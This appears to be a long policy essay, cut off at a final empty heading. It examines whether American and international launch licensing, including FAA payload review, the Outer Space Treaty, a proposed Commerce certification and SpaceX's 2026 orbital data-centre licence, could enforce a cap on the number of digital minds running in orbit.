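# Launch Licensing as a Way to Keep Orbital Computing Hardware Under Terrestrial Rules

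## Digital minds, population caps and why launch matters

A launch licence is a state's permission to fly a rocket. States issue these licences mainly to prevent accidents, and some also review the payload, or what the rocket carries. If societies one day limit how many digital minds may run at once, someone could try to run more of them on computers in orbit, and governments could try to keep those computers on the ground by refusing launch licences. No country has such a limit now. Computers in orbit are a nearer prospect. In early 2026 SpaceX applied for an American licence to launch and operate up to a million data-centre satellites, and Google and several start-ups also have orbital computing projects.

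### What a digital mind is and why numbers matter

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It could be an emulation, which reproduces a particular human brain in software, or an AI system with experiences or interests that matter morally. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman start from the thesis that consciousness depends on the right computational structure and could therefore arise in silicon as well as in neurons. The philosopher John Searle, among others, rejected that thesis. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman thought it "not obvious" whether any AI systems of the time were conscious to some degree.

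One of their propositions is that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal. Therefore only running copies count, not files stored on a disk. Speed also matters, because a mind that runs a thousand times faster lives through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.

Copying makes these numbers a political matter. Humans take about two decades to raise an adult, whereas software can be copied exactly and immediately wherever hardware is free to run it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that population changes that would take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of a lifetime. If there were enough hardware, a thousand minds that doubled in number every month would outnumber humanity in under two years.

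Bostrom and Shulman trace the consequences for institutions that most people accept. If a government pays everyone a basic income, and digital minds have as good a claim to it as humans do, an equal payment divided among ever more claimants falls below what a human needs to live on, towards the much smaller sum that keeps a program running. Sending the money where it does the most good would also leave humans short, since the amount that buys a human one day of life might buy a digital mind a year. Elections are vulnerable too, because under one person, one vote, whoever can afford the most copies wins. Bostrom and Shulman add a reason that concerns the minds themselves, which is that a firm making minds for profit may have none of a parent's sympathy for them and, without regulation, might create minds whose lives go badly.

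Shulman and Bostrom base their remedy on a thought experiment in which people can pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and take out a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably restrict the practice before it bankrupted them. The two mention two ways to do so: a bond that prospective parents post in advance to cover the child's needs, and reproductive permits that the state hands out by quota. For elections, they suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates. A quota system with a fixed total would have the same effect as a population cap, a legal ceiling on how many instances may run, though none of these proposals is quite a cap itself. They hold these ideas loosely, and in 2023 they still thought it premature to call for government regulation on behalf of digital minds.

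### The objection from the minds a cap excludes

A population cap may wrong the minds it keeps out. Liberal societies let parents decide whether to have children, and Shulman and Bostrom concede that the restrictions they discuss would infringe reproductive liberty if a state imposed them on humans. They also ask whether discriminating between humans and digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. Bostrom had earlier proposed two principles with Eliezer Yudkowsky that make this worry more specific. Under them, beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came into existence. A cap that applies to emulations but not to humans seems to violate both principles.

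The ethics of a population cap depend heavily on whether the minds it excludes have ever run. On a "person-affecting" view of ethics, which recognises duties only to those who exist, leaving a mind uncreated harms nobody. Anyone who thinks that good new lives add value to the world will disagree, and will suspect that a low cap forgoes most of the value the future could hold. The person-affecting argument does not apply to minds that already exist. Bostrom and Shulman compare reviving an emulated human to waking someone from a coma. If they are right, keeping a once-running mind in storage merely to meet a cap is much like a hospital keeping a patient in a coma when it could wake them.

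Defenders of a limit can answer that equal status does not entail equal rules. Beings that can copy themselves at will pose a problem that humans do not, and the reactor example suggests that humans would accept limits if they posed it too. A rule that applies to anyone with this ability is much less open to comparison with racial laws than a rule that applies to minds made of silicon. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a division of resources that leaves 0.01% to humans and gives the rest to digital minds with a great capacity for well-being. Measured by total welfare, this is about 99.99% as good as giving those minds everything. By ordinary human standards, it might be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. This is a reason to prefer a generous cap to a tight one. Together, these arguments support some limit on the rate of copying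 better than they support a permanent ceiling, and they lend very little support to leaving existing minds switched off.

### Why a limit would fall on hardware

A society could not enforce any limit on the number of digital minds by counting files, because files cross borders in seconds. Bostrom and Shulman observe that someone could create, imprison or mistreat digital minds inside a computer without anyone outside noticing. They conclude that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing such minds, including privately owned machines.

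Limiting hardware also lets a regulator limit the number and speed of digital minds together. Suppose one subjective second of a mind's life takes *c* operations, and a machine performs *C* operations per second. The machine can then support at most *C*/*c* subjective seconds of life per second of clock time, whether it runs many slow minds or a few fast ones. This limit loosens whenever programmers find a more efficient way to run the same mind, because *c* falls, and nobody can yet say what *c* is.

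*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual legal grounds for jurisdiction over computing hardware on Earth: a state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, and over what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. In the paper's sample of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, American companies operated 48% by investment value, which gives Washington grounds to claim jurisdiction at many sites on foreign soil. Richardson and colleagues warn that a claim of jurisdiction is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement power and on whether the company cooperates. With a building, at least, the means of enforcement are clear, because officials can enter it or cut off its electricity.

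The general-purpose chips that could run digital minds also run other AI work, so a rule aimed at digital minds affects everyone's computing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical controls on AI hardware, the mechanisms that work best for verification and enforcement also raise the most severe political objections. They collect information about how customers use their machines, and they concentrate control over computing in ways that incumbent firms or authoritarian governments could abuse. To address the privacy objection, Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector, so far only an idea, that would examine a private machine, report whether a crime is under way and then erase its memory of the inspection.

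### The argument for launch control

A computer in orbit is outside any country's territory. This hardly mattered until recently, but it could matter a good deal if orbital data centres become economical. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that they will cost the same as data centres on Earth once launch prices fall to about $100 per kilogram, from roughly $1,500 at the time of writing. Assuming no transformative advance in AI, it forecasts that they will not provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but could account for much of the new capacity built in the following decade. Slow links between satellites make orbit a poor place to train large AI models, but it is better suited to running existing ones, which is what someone trying to evade a population cap would need to do.

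The case for enforcing a cap at the launch site goes as follows:

1. Digital minds need hardware to run on.
2. Hardware reaches orbit only by rocket.
3. Few states and companies can launch rockets to orbit.
4. Every launch needs a state's authorization.
5. Therefore states can decide what computes in orbit.

Digital minds in orbit need hardware, but an operator could launch an ordinary data-centre satellite and send the minds to it by radio afterwards. Orbital computing will depend on rockets until someone manufactures chips away from Earth.

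Few rockets can launch orbital computing at scale, but many can launch small amounts. In May 2026 Forethought regarded Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX was developing, as the only near-term route to orbital computing at scale. China's Long March 9 was not due to fly before 2030, and New Glenn, from Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin, lifts 45 tonnes to low orbit, compared with 150 to 200 for Starship. In the study's slower scenario, four gigawatts of orbital computing take 1,095 launches. The site approvals then in force allowed Starship 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt, so they already set a crude limit on orbital computing, although nobody had designed them to do so. A 60-kilogram satellite has carried an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, and many rockets can lift that much.

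Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A state that must authorize a launch may have no legal ground to refuse it because of what the satellite will compute. The state may also have no way to find out what the satellite will compute, and no way to control it after launch.

In August 2026 Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, made a related argument that he called "AI policy as launchpad governance". He observes that many governments now have some leverage over AI. California has it because companies develop AI there, the European Union because it controls a large market, and a county because it hosts a data centre. Once the chips are in space, much of that leverage passes to the launch sites and to two American agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees commercial spaceflight, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which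 oversees the satellites' radio links. Governments would then control "future launches over present deployments". Leicht therefore wants a remote shut-off installed before launch, under rules settled in advance, because an improvised one would give too much power to whoever controlled it. He also expects launch sites to be valuable. Norway, New Zealand and Australia are among the countries with a suitable path over the ocean, and companies may look among them for favourable terms.

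He writes about AI in general and does not discuss population caps. His reasoning applies only partly to caps, because a government that fears a runaway AI needs to stop a particular machine at a particular time, while a cap requires a continuing count. The essay *How to make the future better* offers a precedent for counting at launch, since it lists the number of objects sent into orbit among the things an agreement on space might regulate.

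Launch would serve as a chokepoint in the supply chain only if operators could not avoid it, few actors controlled it, and those actors were willing to refuse launches. A refusal means little to an operator who can take the same satellite to another country's rocket. A handful of launch providers can reach an agreement more easily than a hundred, but with every refusal a company loses a customer, and a government may lose an advantage over its rivals.

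A reviewer judging whether a satellite is safe needs facts such as its mass, orbit and fuel, but applying a cap would require knowing how much computing the satellite holds and, ideally, what will run on it. A cap also has to bind for as long as the hardware works, whereas a launch is over in minutes. Whoever controls launches keeps some influence after that because the hardware decays. Forethought assumes that about 9% of an orbital data centre's computing fails beyond repair each year, or 38% over five years, so an operator denied further launches would slowly lose computing capacity.

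### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

The premise about authorization rests on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the founding agreement of space law, which 98 states had ratified by 2008, including every major space power. Its first two articles make outer space free for all states to use and bar any state from claiming territory there. Since no state owns the place, the treaty's drafters attached the law to the object and to those who operate it. The lawyers Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026) argue in *In orbit* that data centres in space are therefore subject to regulation. Others sometimes infer from the first two articles that orbit is lawless, a claim made in the title of a 2026 commentary for the legal news site JURIST, *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance*. Most of the rules for objects and their operators are in three of the treaty's articles, which UNOOSA's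 *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* prints alongside the later conventions that expand on them.

Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for "national activities" in space, and the activities of private companies require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The rule was a Cold War compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted no private enterprise in space, and the United States, which did not want to rule it out. *The Origins of Authorisation* (von der Dunk, 2011) calls this "private activity but public responsibility". General international law makes a state responsible for a private company only indirectly, when the state has failed to take due care, but in space the state is responsible for the company's acts as for its own. A commentary from the International Institute of Space Law adds that this applies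 whatever the state's national space law contains.

Article VII makes the launching state liable for damage. The 1972 Liability Convention defines a launching state as one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Liability is absolute for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, and depends on fault for damage to another state's objects in space. Lupi and de Sá e Frade note that the drafters had physical damage in mind, not lost data or interrupted services. Running too many minds on a satellite causes no physical damage, so fear of liability gives a state no reason to ask what a satellite computes, though it does give the state good reason to ask whether the satellite might fall or collide.

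Under Article VIII, the state that lists a space object in its register, called the state of registry, keeps "jurisdiction and control" over the object while it is in space. Under the Registration Convention, only a launching state can register an object, and if there are several, they must agree on which one will. Suppose a Brazilian company buys a launch from an American firm that flies from Norway. On a broad reading of the rules, which treats a company's launch or purchase as its state's own, all three countries are launching states, all three are liable, and one of them registers the satellite.

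In von der Dunk's analysis, the country that provided the territory can refuse the launch or attach conditions to it, but it loses legal control over the operator once the satellite separates from the rocket and a ground station elsewhere takes over. It still stays liable indefinitely: "once a launching state, always a launching state". He advises a country in this position to insist on being the state of registry. The same advice would suit a country with a population cap, because registration would give it continuing legal power over the computer after its brief power over the launch ends.

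The scheme has gaps. The JURIST commentary assigns the duty of supervision to the launching state, but Article VI assigns it to the "appropriate" state, a term the treaty doesn't define. Experts also disagree about which activities count as "national": those of a state's nationals, those for which it is a launching state, or those within its jurisdiction in any form. This disagreement matters when a satellite is sold in orbit. If the buyer's country had no part in the launch, it cannot become the state of registry, yet it would be responsible for the new owner's activities on two of the three readings. An operator could therefore launch a data-centre satellite under a government with a cap and sell it to a buyer whose government has none. Launches from the high seas create another gap because they involve no state's territory, and a state can close it only by licensing its nationals wherever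 they operate. The JURIST commentary is more convincing when it points out that no court can seize a server in orbit, even though the law still applies there.

The Outer Space Treaty leaves the content of authorization to each state, which is both the largest opening for a population cap and the largest obstacle to one. *Space AI* (2025) lists licensing laws in Britain, France, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa, and mentions duties including insurance, liability and debris control. *By the Outer Space Treaty's Own Terms, The U.S. Complies* (Ground Based Space Matters, 2016) argues that each country may define "authorization", "continuing supervision" and even "activities" for itself, and that a country complies with Article VI even when it decides that some activity needs no oversight. *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity* (Montgomery, 2018) disputes the FAA's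 suggestion that Article VI by itself empowers the agency to keep unauthorized companies out of space. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA, 2025) accepts that the United States meets its treaty duty but complains that the country has no explicit process for authorizing new kinds of activity in orbit.

A government that wanted its launch licences to enforce a population cap would have to write the cap into its own law. That law could apply to its territory, its nationals and the satellites on its register, but it could not stop another state from launching the same computers, because Article I of the Outer Space Treaty leaves space free for all states to use.

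## What American launch licensing checks about a payload

The United States accounted for 217 of the world's 329 commercial launches in 2025, according to Department of Transportation figures in *U.S. Space Dominance* (Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2026), so American licences would matter most if launch licensing were used to enforce a population cap. American law already provides for a payload check before a commercial launch. The officials who carry it out currently have no clear ground for refusing a satellite because of what it will compute, but Congress could give them one without much change to the launch law.

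### Who needs an American licence

Section 50904 of Title 51 of the U.S. Code, *Restrictions on launches, operations, and reentries*, contains the basic rules. Anyone who launches a rocket from American soil needs a licence from the Secretary of Transportation, who delegates the work to the FAA. American citizens and companies organised under American law need one wherever they launch. An American rocket company that flies from New Zealand therefore needs permission from both the United States and New Zealand. For American companies, this closes the gap that the treaty leaves for launches from the high seas.

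The law is looser for a foreign company that Americans control. Outside any country's territory, such a company needs an American licence unless an agreement gives a foreign government jurisdiction over the launch. Inside a foreign country, it needs one only if that country has agreed that the United States has jurisdiction. An American parent could set up a launch subsidiary under a willing foreign government, and the FAA would have no authority over the subsidiary's payloads, though export controls might stop the parent from sending it a rocket.

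The licence requirement applies to whoever launches the rocket. A satellite owner who buys a ride doesn't launch the rocket, so on the wording of the statute an American company can book a foreign company's rocket, flying from foreign soil, without an FAA licence or payload review. This would be a simpler way to evade an American cap than founding a subsidiary.

### How the review works

The FAA reviews payloads under section 450.43 of its regulations, *Payload review and determination* (eCFR). A rocket company normally requests the review as part of its licence application, but according to the FAA's *Payload Reviews*, an applicant can also request one separately and in advance. The FAA decides whether the payload has every licence it needs, and whether launching it would jeopardize public health and safety, the safety of property, national security, foreign policy interests or the international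 obligations of the United States.

Applicants must give the payload's name and function, its dimensions, weight and composition, its owner and operator, and any foreign ownership. They must also report hazardous and radioactive materials, the risk of explosion, the planned orbits, and the point in flight at which the payload leaves the launch company's control. They must describe what the payload will do over its whole life, including its disposal, and any encryption of its stored data or radio links. The list does not include computing capacity, but a reviewer could learn a good deal about it from the entries on function, composition and planned operations. The FAA may also demand any other information it needs to judge the launch on the grounds above.

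The entry on composition has been stricter since March 2024. The FAA's *Policy on Requiring Disclosure of Payload Contents* (2024) requires a complete manifest of the payload, including hosted payloads, which are items that use the power, mass or space of a larger spacecraft and may belong to someone else. A tray of AI chips bolted into another company's communications satellite would be a hosted payload, so the applicant would be legally required to list it. If the manifest gave the model and quantity of the chips, a reviewer could estimate how many operations per second the satellite could perform. The Secretary may also require on-site verification that a launch matches its application, so an inspector could in principle open the satellite and count the chips.

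The FAA consults the Department of Defense about national security and the State Department about foreign policy and international obligations. It can also consult NASA and any other federal agency with authority over one of the listed interests. The rule names no agency responsible for AI, but its wording would let one take part if Congress gave it authority over one of those interests.

For satellites built in series, the FAA can review a whole class of payload at once and then verify each one before launch. An operator with thousands of near-identical data-centre satellites would probably want this. Checking each satellite against an already reviewed design works well for safety, because the hundredth copy is about as safe as the first. To apply a cap on computing, reviewers would also have to know how much computing the operator already had in orbit.

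If an issue might block the launch, the FAA informs the applicant in writing, and the applicant can respond or amend the application. The FAA must explain any denial in writing, and the applicant can seek further review. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition, suspension, and end of launches, operation of launch sites* lets the Secretary immediately stop even a licensed launch on grounds of safety, property, national security or foreign policy.

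Neither the rule nor the FAA's explanations of it describe an actual refusal. This is only weak evidence that refusals are rare, because the FAA sends a denial to the applicant and the rule does not require it to publish anything. An applicant who receives a written warning can also change the payload before the FAA decides.

### Satellites that already have a radio licence

The FAA's safety and policy review does not cover payloads that the American government owns or operates, so a federal agency could put its own mind-hosting computers in orbit without it. The review also excludes "those aspects of payloads" that the FCC or the Department of Commerce regulates. Commercial satellites generally need an FCC licence for their radio links, and how much this exemption matters for orbital data centres depends on how much of a satellite the FCC regulates.

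The exemption used to be much wider. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Payloads not subject to review* (2011), the FAA did not review any payload that was subject to FCC regulation. The current text exempts only the aspects that the FCC regulates, and the FCC interpreted those narrowly in July 2026 when it approved the radio links of Eärendil-1, a 142-kilogram satellite from Reflect Orbital. The satellite will unfold a mirror 18 metres on a side and test whether it can light up spots on the ground at night. The FCC had received nearly 1,900 public comments, most of them opposed, according to The Space Review's *Getting to yes—or no*. Astronomers feared for their telescopes and warned that the light could briefly blind pilots and drivers. The FCC replied that effects on astronomy fell outside its review, and that the operation of the mirror was too remote from its decision about radio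 spectrum.

A satellite's computing seems at least as unrelated to radio spectrum as a mirror is. If the FCC does not regulate the computing, it is not exempt from FAA review. On this reading, an FCC licence, such as the one SpaceX obtained for its data-centre satellites, does not stop the FAA from examining the computers on board.

The statute makes that reading less secure. Section 50904(c) first directs the Secretary to establish whether a payload has all the licences it requires. It then lets the Secretary prevent a launch on grounds of safety, security or foreign policy "if no license, authorization, or permit is required". A data-centre satellite requires an FCC licence, so the clause, taken literally, gives the FAA no power to block it, whatever the regulation provides. The FAA could answer that a radio licence covers only the radio, or rely on a different provision that lets the Secretary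 add requirements to protect the same interests, but a court might not accept either argument. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Space-based Data Centers* points out that the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision limits agencies' power to make rules without explicit direction from Congress.

Even if the FAA may review the computers, it needs a ground for refusal. It could not cite safety or property, since running too many minds causes no physical damage. If the United States had joined an agreement limiting digital minds, the State Department could object that a launch would breach an international obligation. That ground appears in the regulation but not in section 50904(c), so the FAA would be wise to cite foreign policy as well. Without an agreement, an administration could still declare that unlicensed minds threatened national security, a term that is not among the 27 definitions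 in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*. A purely moral objection, such as that the minds would lead miserable lives, fits none of the permitted grounds.

A separate permit would avoid most of these difficulties. Section 50904(b) allows a licence holder to launch a payload only if the payload complies with every American law on launching payloads. If Congress made it illegal to launch mind-hosting compute without a permit from a new regulator, the FAA would have to check for that permit as it now checks for the FCC's, and would not need to form its own view about digital minds. Congress would have to make the permit a condition of launching, because a law that only limited what operators run in orbit might not count as a law about launches.

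### Moon Express and the promise that outlasts the launch

In 2016 the FAA had to decide whether payload review could cover a Moon landing. Moon Express, an American start-up, wanted to land a small spacecraft there, and no agency had clear authority over such a mission. SpaceNews reported that the company added information to its payload application that the rules did not require, including how the lander would avoid interfering with other spacecraft and how the company would follow planetary protection, the practice of not contaminating other worlds. The company applied on 8 April, and the FAA made a favourable determination on 20 July after consulting other agencies, including the State Department and NASA.

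The FAA explained its reasoning in a fact sheet, *Moon Express Payload Review Determination*. The agency could enforce the statements in the company's application under American launch law, so the pre-launch review created duties that would continue after launch. For this mission, the FAA and the State Department agreed that enforcing those statements would satisfy Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, including its requirement for continuing supervision.

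A data-centre operator could make the same kind of promise. It might agree to run no more than a stated number of minds and to give a regulator access to its usage records. The satellite would be out of reach after launch, but the FAA could still act against the company if it broke its promise. The regulator would need some way to detect a breach.

Moon Express volunteered the extra information because it wanted an approval, whereas an operator hoping to evade a cap would want to disclose as little as possible. The company's chief executive, Bob Richards, said the decision removed the most serious barrier to its plans. The FAA limited the decision to a single mission and warned that other unusual missions might not receive a favourable determination unless Congress gave the agency more authority. George Nield, who then ran the FAA's commercial space office, called the approach "a band-aid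 fix because the system is broken". The FAA's warning implied that it could turn away a mission because nobody had the power to supervise it, a reading of Article VI that Montgomery disputes.

### What a compute ban could copy from the advertising ban

Congress has forbidden some launches because of what the payload is for. Since 2000, under the U.S. Code's *Space advertising*, the Secretary of Transportation may not license the launch of a payload containing material "to be used for the purposes of obtrusive space advertising". Advertising is obtrusive if a person on the ground could recognise it without a telescope or other device. A logo on the side of a rocket remains legal. The Secretary does not have to show that obtrusive advertising would endanger anyone before refusing a license.

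Congress could write the same prohibition for unlicensed mind-hosting compute, and a moral reason for the cap would be enough, without support from the FAA's existing grounds. But the FAA would have trouble applying it, because a satellite that will run digital minds may be identical to one that will answer customer-service queries, and its operator can load the minds by radio a year after launch. An orbital billboard is easier to catch because engineers must design it to be visible from hundreds of kilometres away. A reviewer can recognise it from the drawings, and if the reviewer misses it, anyone beneath it can report the breach.

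The words "to be used" are also a problem because they refer to the operator's plan at the time of launch. An operator who launched a data centre intending ordinary use and later filled it with minds would not have broken such a ban, and one who had planned this all along could claim to have changed plans. If the Secretary refuses a licence, the applicant has a right to a hearing on the record and then to judicial review. The FAA would therefore need evidence of the operator's intentions, which careful operators would not put in writing.

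Congress could get round this by regulating capacity. It could forbid the launch of any payload able to perform more than a given number of operations per second unless the operator held a hosting permit. Reviewers could check capacity from the manifest and by inspection. But the law would cover every powerful AI satellite, including those that never run a mind, and would amount to a general licence for orbital computing. An operator could also split its hardware among many small satellites, so the limit would have to apply to its whole fleet. More efficient software would let satellites already in orbit host more minds than the regulator had allowed for, so the permit would need conditions on use that continued after launch. The launch check would ensure that every operator had a permit.

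Banning payloads by purpose also raises disputes about definitions. The mirror on Eärendil-1 may appear as bright as the full moon from the ground, but the ban on obtrusive advertising does not cover it because it is not an advertisement. People agree less about what a mind is than about what an advertisement is, so operators of AI systems would have much more room to argue that theirs were not minds.

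In the same 2000 law, Congress asked the President to negotiate with foreign launching nations for agreements against obtrusive space advertising. The law defined those nations much as the Liability Convention defines launching states. Without such agreements, an advertiser whom the FAA turned away could use a foreign rocket. An operator of digital minds could do the same.

### Environmental waivers and faster launches

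The American government has sought more launches and faster approvals since 2025. In August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14335, which directed the Department of Transportation to reduce regulatory barriers and the Department of Commerce to propose a way to authorize novel missions. A National Space Transportation Policy followed in August 2026. Inman and colleagues report that the government expects more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030, and that the Department of Transportation expects as many as 10,000 a year, or about 27 a day, by 2035. At that rate, estimating the computing capacity of every payload would require many more reviewers or a largely automated process.

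On 30 July 2026 the FAA proposed to waive 13 environmental, historic-preservation and natural-resource laws for launch licences and launch sites. The comment period closed at the end of August. Adams and Reese's *All Systems Go* singles out the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires the FAA to review environmental effects before it issues a licence. The proposal would not change the grounds for refusing a payload. It could affect orbital computing indirectly, because companies could open sites and add flights sooner, and the launch limits in Starship's site approvals might become easier to raise.

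Whether environmental law applies to the satellites themselves is a separate dispute. Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) reports that in 2025 the FCC proposed to exclude operations in space from environmental review, arguing that their effects occur entirely outside American jurisdiction. Orbital data centres have made the question more pressing. An environmental review might delay such a satellite, but it would not assess how many minds the satellite could run.

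The FAA's legal method threatens a population cap more than the waivers themselves do. The launch statute lets the Secretary declare by regulation, after consulting the agency concerned, that a requirement of another federal law is not a condition of a launch licence. The Secretary must first decide that the requirement is not necessary to protect public health and safety, property, national security and foreign policy. A later administration that disliked a population cap could use this power against it, because a cap does not obviously protect any of those things. A cap would need wording like that of the advertising ban, which is much better protected because it applies "notwithstanding" any other provision of law and forbids the Secretary to waive the licence requirement for an offending launch.

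Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) discusses the proposed waivers alongside the FCC's decision on the mirror. The law firm thinks both agencies are limiting themselves to the interests Congress assigned them. If so, neither is likely to consider the number of digital minds in orbit until Congress tells it to.

### A voluntary certificate for novel missions

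The proposal most likely to change payload review comes from the Department of Commerce's Office of Space Commerce. Since 2015, Congress and successive administrations have argued over who should authorize missions that no existing licence covers. The Obama administration chose the Department of Transportation, while a bill that nearly passed in 2018 would have given the job to Commerce, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026). In 2023 the White House proposed dividing the job between the two departments, and a House bill would have given it to Commerce alone. Congress acted on neither plan, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

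In March 2026 the Office published its own plan, *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (Office of Space Commerce, 2026). It places orbital computing among the activities that "fall outside of the existing legislative authorities", and it includes orbital data centres among the missions that may need their own commitments. Companies could apply for a Space Commerce Certification, which is voluntary because the Office has no power to require it. The Secretary of Commerce would have to decide within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagreed, and would have to approve unless one of four grounds applied:

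- the applicant is unlikely or unable to keep its commitments;
- the mission would probably harm national security;
- it would probably breach international obligations or damage foreign relations;
- it would probably endanger the public or other operations in space to an unacceptable degree.

Even on one of these grounds, an agency that objected would have to show that the risk was specific and compelling, that its proposed remedy would work, that the government could not already deal with the risk, and that no less restrictive remedy would do. An agency would have difficulty showing this for an objection based on a population cap, because the harm comes from the total number of minds and one more satellite adds little to that total. The operator could also offer to limit how it used the satellite, which would be less restrictive than a refusal.

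The plan would let the FAA accept a certificate in place of its own review of national security, foreign policy and international obligations. The FAA would still check public safety and property. The parts of payload review that could most plausibly support a cap would then move into a process with a presumption of approval.

The certificate would add supervision after launch, which payload review mostly lacks. A certified operator would have to report material changes, including a change of ownership or control, and might have to confirm periodically that it was keeping its commitments. If someone tried to escape a cap by selling a satellite in orbit, the government would learn of the sale from the operator's report. The Office could revoke the certificate of an operator who broke its commitments, but the computer would keep running unless another regulator acted. An operator who meant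 to evade a cap would also have little reason to apply for a certificate.

In November 2026 the Office of Space Commerce chose four companies for a pilot and published a draft application form. Its *Space Commerce Certification* presents this as a way to get companies to "yes". Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that the certification may add to the uncertainty it is meant to reduce. The Disruptive Competition Project wants Congress to go further by giving one regulator authority over novel activities and stating that operators in space must follow the same rules as operators on the ground wherever those rules apply. Under such a law, a cap on American data centres would extend to American satellites without a separate launch ban.

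Taylor Jordan, who directs the Office, told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that Congress could make the certification mandatory. The Space Review notes that a system that can approve novel missions can also refuse them if a government's priorities change.

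## SpaceX's 2026 licence for a million data-centre satellites

An American company can put a data centre in orbit without a Space Commerce Certification, but it needs an FCC licence if the satellites use radio. SpaceX applied for a licence in January 2026 for Starmind, a system of up to a million satellites, and received it in November. The FCC dealt with radio interference, debris and deployment deadlines. None of the reported conditions limits how much computing the satellites may do or what they may run.

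### The application and its opponents

SpaceX filed its application on 30 January 2026, and the FCC invited comments five days later. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes satellites flying between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up, many of them in sun-synchronous orbits, which can provide almost constant sunlight. The satellites would send data by laser to one another and to SpaceX's Starlink broadband satellites, which would pass it on to the ground. SpaceX wanted radio frequencies for the Starmind satellites only to track them and send them commands. It called the project a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can harness all the energy of its star.

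SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive several rules, including one that required licensees to deploy their satellites on a schedule and another that required them to post a bond they could lose if they fell behind.

Kuiper Systems (which runs Amazon's broadband satellites), the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society petitioned the FCC to refuse the licence. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) responds to them and to other commenters. Amazon had called the plan speculative and anticompetitive, and had warned of a "wall of satellites" obstructing other companies' launches. SpaceX replied that the whole system would occupy 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres in altitude. Blue Origin wanted the licence to state that it gave SpaceX no right to particular orbits. NASA asked SpaceX to consider the effects on the agency's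 missions, and SpaceX promised to share its deployment schedules in advance.

The section headings of SpaceX's reply cover crowded orbits, launch windows, collisions, radio interference, astronomy, the atmosphere, environmental law and the waivers. No heading mentions what the computers would run. Press accounts of the final order describe objections on the same subjects. The public sent many informal comments, so someone may have raised the issue, but it played no visible part in the decision.

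Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has described Starmind as a "sentient sun", according to a report in *The Independent* quoted in *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026). The phrase is probably rhetorical, and SpaceX's filings describe ordinary AI services for businesses and consumers. But a company could give the FCC the same description of a system that hosts digital minds.

### What the licence requires

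The FCC's Space Bureau, the office that handles satellite applications, approved most of SpaceX's request on 25 November 2026 and put off a decision on the rest. The approval was the first American authorization for a constellation of orbital data centres. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that the agency is still reviewing other companies' proposals.

The FCC did not waive the deadlines altogether. SpaceX must have one satellite working by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. A satellite counts towards a deadline only once it is operating in its assigned orbit, as GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) explains. The licence runs for 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works.

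SpaceX has twelve years to deploy half its satellites and fourteen to deploy them all, compared with the six and nine years that operators generally had under the rule it wanted waived. It also posts no bond, because new rules exempt systems like this one.

The main unresolved issue is debris. The order allows satellites in six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometres. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for the two bands below 600 kilometres, but the company must submit a final plan with an application to change its licence before it uses the other four. The FCC normally requires dead satellites to burn up in the atmosphere within five years. SpaceX asked to move some of the higher ones into disposal orbits around the Earth or into orbit around the Sun instead, and the FCC deferred that request.

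In the sample layout that SpaceX gave the FCC in March, all 998,240 satellites fly at 686 kilometres or higher. If the company keeps to a similar layout, it must return to the FCC with the second application before it deploys most of the fleet. If the US government adopted a population cap in the meantime, that application would be a convenient time to attach new conditions, provided that Congress had given the FCC or another agency the power to do so.

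SpaceX must also report twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered the atmosphere and how often operators moved satellites to avoid a collision. A cap needs a similar continuing count. Adding total computing capacity to the report would take SpaceX very little effort, but the FCC would need a reason to ask for it and a way to check the figure.

The deployment deadlines conflict with a cap on satellite numbers. The FCC imposes them to keep companies from holding unused frequencies that others could use, so an operator risks losing its rights if it launches too few satellites. A cap would require the same operator to stop launching at a certain number. If Congress passed one, it would have to exempt orbital data centres from the deployment schedule, or companies could face penalties for obeying the cap.

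### What the FCC left to others

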